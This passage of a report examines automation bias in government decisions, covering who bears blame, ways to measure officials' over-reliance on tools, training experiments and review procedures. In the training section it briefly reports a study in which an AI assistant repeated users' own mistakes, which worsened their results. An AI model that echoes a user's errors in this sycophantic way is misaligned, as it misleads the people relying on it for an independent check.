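Green's last argument is about who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. Frontline officials are closest to the decision, but they don't choose the tool, its cut-off or their caseload. Green describes a case in which a false face match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief also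 admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more to blame than the detective, because they had chosen to use such a system in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

An agency can also use the reviewer to defend a tool before anything goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps staff decide what support jobseekers get. When the public objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion". Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court let one man's sentence stand because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it raises the worries the court had set aside.

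Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that an operator can remain responsible for a decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence. If so, an official may accept the blame because they believe the judgement was entirely their own.

But blame doesn't always fall on the most junior person. In Fargo, the police chief first pointed to the prosecutor and the judge, and Angela Lipps is suing the city as well as the detective. Individuals can also be at fault, and Green accepts that the Detroit investigators could have been more thorough. His examples show that leaders can use a reviewer to deflect blame, but not how often they do.

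Green also argues that even perfect review would be a problem, because it would make it harder for critics to say that an agency shouldn't use the tool at all. This is convincing for tools that people oppose whether or not they are accurate, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance. It is much less convincing for a benefits flag that people oppose because it is often wrong. If caseworkers catch the wrong flags, they have met that objection, so for such tools the argument about responsibility depends on how well review works.

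### Deciding before anyone uses the tool

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, which means showing that:

- the tool is not one that governments should never use, a category in which he puts facial recognition and predictive policing;
- the decision does not depend so heavily on individual judgement that an algorithm has no place in it;
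- rigorous and transparent tests show the tool to be accurate and fair;
- experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, show that staff can oversee it and decide better with it.

The agency would also have to plan how to monitor staff afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial differences. It would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018, which requires city departments to get the council's approval, decided after a public meeting, before they use surveillance technology.

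This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, who are also the ones who can reject it. But when the evidence is missing, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, and they can be biased too. The Colorado teams investigated Black children at nearly twice the rate of others when they had no score to consult.

Laboratory tests may not settle the question either. The European experiment gave reviewers nothing to check the AI against, and a similar test in Colorado might have led the county to reject a tool that seems to have reduced harm to children. The researchers found that apparent benefit only because staff used the tool on real cases. An elected body could get the same kind of evidence by approving a limited randomised trial with a fixed end date, then vote again once it has the results.

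## How can officials and supervisors tell that reliance has gone too far?

To judge whether staff rely too much on a tool, supervisors need to know how many of its mistakes staff catch. The agency therefore has to find out the right answer in at least some cases, which ordinary casework seldom reveals. How often staff agree with the tool is the easiest figure to collect, but two offices with the same agreement rate can differ widely in how many mistakes they catch. In a single case, the most useful check is to set aside the tool's output and everything that came from it and see what evidence is left.

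### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Four measures describe how staff use a tool:

- The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the official's decision matches the tool's output.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that officials follow.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that officials override.
- Final accuracy is the share of all cases that officials decide correctly.

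Suppose two offices each use the same tool to decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In each office, the tool is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100, and staff override it 30 times. Twenty of the overrides in Office A are right, compared with only two in Office B.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% (80 of 100) | 98% (98 of 100) |
| Under-reliance rate | 1.1% (10 of 900) | 3.1% (28 of 900) |
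| Final accuracy | 91.0% | 87.4% |

Office B would have reached 90% accuracy if it had accepted every recommendation, which is better than it did. In yes-or-no cases, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The 97% acceptance rate could even be ideal, if the tool were wrong in exactly 30 cases and staff had caught them all.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported an agreement rate, a measure the review criticises because it ignores whether the advice was correct. The review also found that people's trust in a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, so an agency can't tell from a staff survey about trust whether reliance has gone too far.

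The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses HART in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Durham police in England introduced this tool in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Custody officers frequently followed it, and the EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. But frequent agreement can't prove that, as with the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén. The EDPS is on firmer ground in advising that when staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the agency should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. The agency would then have to show that its staff really are checking.

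### Whether the tool caused the mistake

The over-reliance rate includes mistakes that officials would have made anyway. If Office A's staff would have made 50 of their 80 wrong decisions even without the tool, it caused only the other 30. Telling these two kinds of mistake apart requires a record of what each official thought before seeing the output, like the one in the experiment with physicians.

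Most of the 22 experiments asked participants to decide first and then let them revise their answer. But 20 of the 22 used novices, so an agency shouldn't assume that its own staff would have similar rates. It could collect first answers from its staff by hiding the AI tool's output in a small sample of cases until the official has recorded a view.

When a tool gives a score, researchers can measure how far a person shifts their own answer towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure, called "weight of advice". If a call worker would have rated a family 8, the tool gives 16 and she settles on 14, she has moved three-quarters of the way. Whether she was right to do so depends on the family's true situation.

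### Finding the right answers

An agency often can't tell how accurate its tool and its officials are, because it investigates only the people the tool flags. If a benefits tool flags 100 of 1,000 claims, investigators learn how many of those flags were wrong, but not how many of the other 900 claims contain an error. If an official overrides a flag and closes the claim without an investigation, the agency doesn't learn whether the override was right either.

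Random checks of unflagged cases fill part of this gap. Suppose investigators examine 100 of the 900 unflagged claims as thoroughly as the flagged ones and find errors in five. That suggests about 45 errors among all 900, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 100. Without the check, the agency might assume there were none.

A supervisor can estimate over-reliance in much the same way. In Office A, the supervisor would check all 30 overrides and a random 100 of the 970 accepted outputs, and would find 20 right overrides and probably about eight wrong accepted outputs. From that sample, the supervisor could estimate that staff followed between about 40 and 145 wrong outputs in all, an over-reliance rate of about 67% to 88%. The range is wide, but 130 files are enough to show that staff miss most of the tool's mistakes. The people doing the check shouldn't know what the tool or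 the first official concluded, or they may defer to those conclusions too.

Supervisors can check for over-reliance with seeded test cases, whose right answers are known from the start. They attach a wrong AI output to each test case and place it among real ones. The output might be a candidate list that doesn't include the culprit, or a flag for undeclared wages on a file that contains proof the job had ended. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* that used a similar method. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

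In *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office suggests a related option called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to make sure that its reviewers' input is meaningful.

Some test cases should have correct outputs, or an official who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If 20 officials each receive five wrong outputs and together they follow 60 of the 100, the office's over-reliance rate is roughly 50 to 70%. Five cases are too few to judge any one official. Supervisors have to withdraw the test cases before they lead to a letter, a visit or an arrest. Officials who know about the tests may check more carefully than usual. That is welcome, but it makes past practice look better than it was.

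Appeals show whether the original decision was right in some real cases, but they rarely uncover errors of omission. When an appeal succeeds, supervisors can learn more by noting what decided it. If the decisive document was already in the file, the official missed or dismissed it, but if the claimant produced it later, the official may have done nothing wrong.

All this takes time and expertise. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare tests of this kind with checklists, which ask, for example, whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. Office B could tick every box, but they accept that test results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. As one solution, they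 suggest adding tests where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

### Failing to see an error and hesitating to act on it

An official may follow a wrong output because they can't see the error, or because they suspect one but don't think their doubts justify overriding the tool. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these two causes using signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the tool. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence.

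Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of the tool's errors that officials override. F is the false alarm rate, the share of its correct outputs that they override, which is also the under-reliance rate. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes about −0.84. A sensitivity of 0 means an official can't tell errors from correct outputs at all, and a higher threshold means they need more evidence before they override.

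Office A has a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a threshold of about 1.6. Office B's sensitivity is about −0.2, which means its staff choose which cases to override slightly less accurately than chance, so telling them to trust their own judgement more would only add mistakes.

An over-reliance rate of 80% also doesn't necessarily mean that staff should override more often. Suppose Office A's manager tells staff to override whenever they have a doubt, and they now catch 50 of the 100 errors. If their sensitivity stays the same, they will also override about 67 correct outputs, up from 10, and final accuracy will fall from 91.0% to 88.3%.

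Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It could be worthwhile if following a wrong output puts an innocent person in jail and rejecting a correct one gives a detective another day's work. It would be much harder to justify if rejecting a correct output left a child in danger. If neither kind of mistake is tolerable, the agency has to make the tool's errors easier to see or stop using the tool for that decision.

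According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an official can see an error only if the evidence is available and the official notices it and interprets it correctly. Staff in the Dutch childcare benefits office had a risk score without reasons, so they lacked the evidence they needed. The school principal in Baltimore County had the cancellation on a phone screen but didn't notice it. An officer who takes any hit in an immigration database as a sign of a past arrest has misinterpreted it.

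A tool can also change people's threshold for making a judgement without changing their accuracy. In an online experiment by Benk and Miller, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and those who also received an explanation needed less still. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

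The lower threshold wasn't necessarily worse, since participants were very reluctant to say "yes" to begin with. Word puzzles are also very different from police work, but "same person" labels had much the same effect on the face-matching volunteers. A police force that tracked only accuracy could miss a shift towards fewer overlooked culprits and more false accusations.

### Signs in a single file

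A supervisor reading one case file cannot judge reliance from rates, but some features of the file should prompt questions. Each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The report presents the output as certain | "The suspect was identified as" a named woman, with no mention of a face search | The writer got the name from a colleague and didn't know that software had produced it |
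| Nobody followed up contrary evidence | The suspect lives 1,000 miles away and no one asked where she was that day | The official did ask, but didn't record it |
| The reasons repeat the tool's wording | A refusal matches the software's report sentence for sentence | The agency requires standard phrases |
| The review was very short | The log shows 15 seconds between opening a 40-page file and approving the output | The official had already read the papers elsewhere |

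Review time is the weakest of these signs unless it is impossibly short. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the fastest group took 29 seconds per puzzle and the slowest took 49, with no significant difference in accuracy. The Los Angeles caseworkers weren't rushing when a chatbot misled them. If the system also records which documents an official opened, a supervisor can tell whether the official read them quickly or not at all.

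The signs are more convincing when they recur in one person's work. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Officials can only show this if the agency keeps some record of accepted outputs. The Home Office's IPIC tool asks for reasons only when staff reject a recommendation, so those who check a recommendation carefully and accept it have little evidence that they did so.

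### The removal test

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a removal test for face searches. The test is to check what reliable evidence would still connect a person to an offence if the algorithm's suggestion were removed from the case file. A witness's choice from a line-up built around the match would also have to be removed.

The test therefore requires tracing how each piece of evidence was obtained. In Angela Lipps's case, nobody would have looked at her driving licence photo without the match, so the detective's comparison of that photo with the video was not independent evidence. The bank records that cleared her would have passed the test.

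None of this is possible unless the file records where the name came from. Eurasia Review recommends keeping the original image, the list of candidates, the search conditions, the reviewing officer's judgement and every later step based on the lead.

The test applies differently when police already have a warrant for a known person and live facial recognition only helps to find them. The case against that person doesn't depend on the software, and officers just have to confirm that they have stopped the right person, which they can do with a passport or a fingerprint.

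In welfare work, a decision can pass this test for bad reasons. If a caseworker sets aside the risk score and still has a payslip that proves undeclared wages, the decision rests on the payslip. But even without a score, the Dutch childcare reviewers could usually have pointed to some small mistake in a family's forms. A supervisor should therefore also ask whether the office would have acted on the same evidence against someone the tool had not flagged. Cutting off a family's benefit over one missing signature would fail this second test.

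### Comparing groups of people

Supervisors have to compare rates across groups to find selective adherence. Suppose that Office A's 1,000 cases concern two groups of 500 people, that the tool is wrong about 50 people in each, and that staff override 15 outputs in each. The tool's error rate and the agreement rate are identical for both groups. But if 14 of the overrides are right in one group and six in the other, the over-reliance rates (the share of wrong outputs that staff accept) are 72% and 88%, and final accuracy is 92.6% and 89.4%. With so few wrong outputs, the gap in over-reliance could still be chance (p≈0.08), so the supervisor would need several more months of cases before concluding that staff were biased.

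Supervisors should calculate separate over-reliance rates for flags and all-clears. An official who is prejudiced against a group will tend to follow wrong flags against its members but overrule wrong all-clears, and these two tendencies can cancel out in a combined rate.

Even with correct figures, officials still have to decide what counts as fair. If a tool wrongly flags 100 people in one group and 50 in another, and staff follow 80% of the wrong flags in both, their over-reliance is equal but twice as many innocent people in the first group are harmed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker conclude that anyone checking for unfairness has to choose a standard first. An agency should choose before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever standard makes it look best.

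Individual officials are unlikely to notice such patterns on their own. Gaube and colleagues treat group fairness as something to monitor across many decisions over days or weeks. Researchers also know little about how well people recognise discrimination. Earlier work mostly speculated about this, and *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes a first step towards measuring it with signal detection theory.

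Supervisors can also compare how thoroughly staff review cases from different groups. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator, gives a recruitment example in which a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because of a low score. In a benefits office, supervisors could compare how many documents staff open before refusing a claim and before approving one, separately for each group of claimants.

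## Which training reduces automation bias?

Training seems to help most when it has staff catch the tool's mistakes for themselves, but in an early experiment it protected people only against the kind of mistake they had practised on. Warnings alone appear to do little. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored much lower when a chatbot gave them wrong diagnoses. People who are good at the underlying job resist bad advice more often, but short courses add little to that skill. Most of this evidence comes from students, doctors and cadets, so an agency would have to test any course on its own staff.

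### Telling people about the bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It reported the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. But training could still reduce the bias, even if it cannot prevent it altogether.

Warnings did not prevent over-reliance in two experiments. Skitka's students still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, and the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment relied on the discriminatory AI as much as on the fair one. Neither experiment had a group that did the same task with the same tool but no warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

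A general warning also gives staff very little to act on. A caseworker who learns that "AI can be wrong" still doesn't know which of today's six flagged cases to doubt, or which document would show the mistake. If the next fifty flags are right, the warning will probably lose its effect.

### Practising on the tool's failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of an aid's failures. The experimenters taught 23 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair, and students could check the aid by clicking on the system's readings. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that worked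 perfectly. The other half trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave them feedback on which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid did not report two of 14 faults. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the first, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. For the second, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first missed fault had the same effect on the warned students as seeing the aid fail in training.

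Officials may never learn that lesson at work. In the simulator, a missed fault eventually pushed the readings far out of range, but a caseworker who closes a fraudulent claim because it has no flag may never find out about the mistake. An exercise with feedback can give officials the experience of discovering such mistakes.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had seen the aid miss faults did no better than the others. Most had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had looked at everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed it, which is the strong form of automation bias. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, against 49% for the rest.

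Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found in 2006 that trainees who experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust one function of a tool while still trusting the others. If a benefits office trains its staff only on false fraud flags, they may check flags more carefully but still approve every unflagged claim without checking it.

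These experiments were small, and the 2008 test came straight after the training, so it could not show how long the effect lasts. An exercise made up entirely of errors by the tool might also teach staff to reject correct advice. Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in automation.

### What a 20-hour AI course left undone

A course on how a tool works might prepare people for more kinds of error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors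 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

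Part of that gap comes from the correct answers that helped the comparison group, not from bad advice that harmed the second group. No group worked without ChatGPT. More importantly for training, every doctor had taken the 20-hour course. It did not make them immune to automation bias, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only doctors with AI training. To measure what a course achieves, researchers would have to decide at random who takes it first.

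General lessons about AI may also not cover the mistakes a particular tool makes in a particular job. Allegheny's hotline staff could have benefited from specific facts about their screening tool, such as that it counted the record of a father who was in jail.

Chatbot users also need to know that a chatbot may repeat their own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios and received advice from an AI assistant. The more of a user's own mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was, and the lower the user's final score. A detective who names his suspect when he asks a chatbot to review the evidence could likewise hear his own theory repeated and mistake it for a second opinion. A course could teach detectives to ask for the review before they mention a suspect.

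### What the West Point comparison can show

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of a similar age. The study compared 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had answered the same survey in 2022. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received an opinion from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

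The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see everything they needed. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and knowledge of AI.

This is a large gap, but the groups differed in much more than training:

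- In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. Guessing would give about 50%, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.
- The cadets were 72% male and the civilians 43%, and 59% of cadets studied science or engineering, against 36%.
- Three years of rapid change in AI separated the two surveys.
- The academy selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, for a small course credit.

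The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five practice aircraft is a rough measure of ability. If AI education were the main cause, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but in the adjusted analysis they did not. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference. Surveying cadets when they arrive and again after their courses would be a better test.

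The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and suggests that algorithm aversion therefore needs its own remedy. That figure is doubtful because the researchers seem to have counted participants who were right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, as rejecting the advice. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals roughly equal the number of all easier trials with AI advice.

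One result suggests that it is worth teaching staff to ask how well a tool has been tested, provided their agency can answer. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. For civilians, the two figures were almost equal.

### Being good at the job

People who know the work better also resist wrong advice better, although they are far from immune. Three experiments compared people with different levels of experience. One is the mammogram study that the EDPS cites, in which the first ten AI suggestions were right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

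| People compared | What the researchers measured when the AI was wrong | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Radiography students and radiographers | Fall in accuracy | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Prolific participants and tutors | Wrong answers, when the AI gave only a label | 75.5% | 66.0% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that even the most experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, got more than half wrong when it was wrong. The tutors' advantage disappeared when the AI explained its answer in writing. Experience may protect officials from over-relying on a bare score, but much less from over-relying on a fluent draft.

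These researchers could not assign experience at random, and people who stay in a profession for years may differ from those who leave. Still, the pattern fits the Dutch civil servants and the Allegheny call workers, who could judge a case without the tool. It also gives agencies a reason to worry about new staff, who may never have done the job without a score.

### Teaching people to compare faces

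Agencies have long trained staff to compare faces, a skill that matters for checking the output of facial recognition tools. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for staff in police, passport, immigration, border and security agencies around the world. All of them taught basic facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Nobody had established that the courses improved accuracy, so they tested 152 novices and 236 practitioners before and after four of them.

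According to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, training that lasts hours or days improves face matching by around 6%, or not at all. *Face matching and metacognition* describes one of the more successful courses, which has only 15 slides and teaches people to "avoid viewing the face as a whole" and to concentrate on ears and facial marks. People get about 75% of pairs right on the tests in that study, so a gain of 6% would still leave them wrong about one pair in five.

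The improvement may not carry over to the job either. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* points out that people's scores on different face-matching tests are only weakly related, and argues that training will therefore improve only very specific abilities. An officer who gets better at comparing two photographs may be no better at comparing a traveller with a passport photo.

Specialist facial examiners, who give expert evidence, outperform the public. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* attributes this to rigorous training and professional experience rather than innate ability alone. Examiners follow an international working group's method, which requires them to describe and compare features across the whole face using standard lists. Experience without such training is a weaker guide to accuracy, as the passport officers did no better than students.

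Some of the difference in how well people recognise faces comes from talent, which an agency can select for. Using data from the Berlin police, Ramon and Vowels (2026) found in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* that officers whom laboratory tests had identified as exceptionally good with faces also did better, as a group, on difficult searches with real police images. A force with a few hundred face searches a year might therefore gain more from sending them all to a few tested specialists than from giving every detective a half-day course.

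Being better at matching faces doesn't necessarily make people less likely to defer to software, however. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* warns that even exceptionally able recognisers could be swayed by pressure to solve a case or by knowing what other experts had decided. A "same person" label from software is the same kind of information, so skilled examiners should compare the faces before seeing it.

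### What a course would need to contain

A course based on this evidence would spend most of its time on cases from the agency's own tool whose right answers are known:

- Trainees work through wrong flags or matches, cases that the tool missed and correct outputs, without knowing which is which, and get feedback after each one. Leaving out any of these would probably leave a gap like the one Bahner and colleagues found.
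- An instructor explains which records the tool reads, how out of date they can be, and for which groups and situations it errs most.
- Trainees practise finding the evidence that would expose each kind of error, such as a letter in the file or a call to an employer, in the time they would have at work.
- Staff who use chatbots or drafting tools compare a fluent but wrong text with the recording or the original source.

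The agency could cheaply test whether the course works by training staff in two waves. Suppose it randomly assigns 100 caseworkers to train in March and another 100 in June, and in April and May adds five wrong and five correct test outputs to each caseworker's work. If the trained group follows 250 of its 500 wrong outputs and the untrained group follows 350, the course has reduced over-reliance. If the trained group also rejects many more of the correct outputs, the course may mostly have taught people to reject outputs, whether right or wrong.

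Training twice a year, as the inspector general recommended for Baltimore County's schools, is a sensible starting point. An agency can then repeat the same test cases after three and six months to see when the effect wears off and staff need a refresher. Staff also need new examples whenever the supplier updates the software, since the update may have removed old mistakes and introduced new ones.

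To stay able to judge cases themselves, staff have to keep deciding some without the tool. An agency could have each official decide one case in twenty this way and have a colleague review the result. New staff could decide all their cases this way for their first months, before they see any scores. If the tool is more accurate than the staff, this will lead to more mistakes, so the agency should choose cases where a mistake is easy to reverse. A late benefit payment, for example, can be corrected within days. The agency should avoid cases where a mistake could leave a child in danger.

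## Which working procedures and screen designs reduce automation bias?

Because officials may forget their training, an agency can also build checks into their working procedures and screens. The best-tested measure is to have officials form their own view before they see the tool's output. In experiments, this reduced over-reliance but left many of the tool's mistakes uncorrected. Explaining the output has usually helped less. The evidence is mostly indirect for blind second reviews, requirements to give written reasons, and corroboration rules such as the detailed one Detroit's police adopted in 2024.

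### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept the tool's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In some rounds participants had no AI, and in others they saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the cognitive forcing rounds, they had to answer first and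 could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of answers that followed the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the pictures the AI got wrong. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. None of the three forcing designs clearly beat the others.

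Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that lets staff choose the screen they like best may end up with the one that misleads them most. On the full decision, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Later studies compared judging a case before and after seeing the AI's assessment. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people assessing a defendant's guilt agreed with a wrong AI assessment more often if they saw it before making their own. Cabitza and colleagues had radiologists and cardiologists make diagnoses in both orders. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy, but also gave wrong advice more influence. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their answer when the AI disagreed, and sometimes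 trusted the AI too much in later cases after it had agreed with them.

Having staff make their own decision before they see the tool's output can replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. This is worthwhile if staff have relevant information that the tool lacks, but not if the tool is much more accurate than they are.

Some officials can't form a view before using the tool, because it supplies the case. For example, a detective may have no suspect until a face search returns one. But the detective can still write down what the image shows, such as the shape of an ear or the absence of a neck tattoo, before opening the candidate list. Similarly, a social worker can note what worried her about a visit before she reads the software's summary. Both steps extend the approach used in the experiments, which did not test them. An officer who receives a live alert has no time for either.

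### Why explanations alone often fail

An explanation should help people notice when a tool is wrong, but only if they read it critically. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people mostly don't, because it takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the tool is, and simply having an explanation can improve that impression.

Several of the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed fit this account. Radiologists who saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI's output became more accurate only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to find disease that wasn't there, probably because they focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In a study of staff selection, complicated explanations added to participants' mental load. But among psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI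 was wrong.

An experiment with 731 people solving mazes may help reconcile these results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an explanation is worth reading if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone.

A caseworker can't check a benefits flag explained only as "income volatility: 0.31", but she can check "Payroll data show £410 from a care home on May 28, but the claim form declares no earnings after April 30" against the two records it cites. Like the heatmap, though, this explanation directs her only to evidence that supports the flag. The screen should also list documents in the file that the tool did not read, such as a letter from the employer.

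Experiments give some support for showing separate facts instead of a single score. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose between job candidates. Those who saw one overall score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were no worse. In another study, students assessing loans relied less on wrong predictions when they also saw information about how lending works.

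### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A reviewer who sees the tool's output and the first official's decision can easily defer to both, much as "same person" labels swayed the volunteers who compared faces. In a blind review, another caseworker therefore receives the file without the flag or the first decision and records her own decision. A third person examines the cases in which the two decisions differ. The evidence for blind review is indirect, since it comes from studies of people who could see someone else's answer.

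The main drawback of blind review is the time it takes. If an office refuses 200 claims a month and a second reading takes 30 minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a month, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. The office could use blind review only for decisions that are hard to reverse, plus a small random sample of the rest.

Blind review also doesn't help when an outdated record misleads both caseworkers. In face matching, an examiner could compare the still image with several candidates in random order without knowing which one a colleague had picked. That would remove the colleague's influence, but an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit might still be the best match on the list.

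### The same question for yes and no

The Home Office's IPIC tool prompts officials to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. An agency can remove this imbalance by asking the same question after either decision: "Which evidence, apart from the tool's output, supports your decision?" This builds the removal test into the form, and an official who has not opened the file will struggle to answer.

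*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the measures that reduce over-reliance, though Buçinca and colleagues did not test it. The paper also warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. At one minute per answer, an official with 50 recommendations a day would spend 50 minutes giving reasons. Asking for reasons after a random fifth of decisions would take ten minutes, and officials would still not know in advance which decisions they would have to justify.

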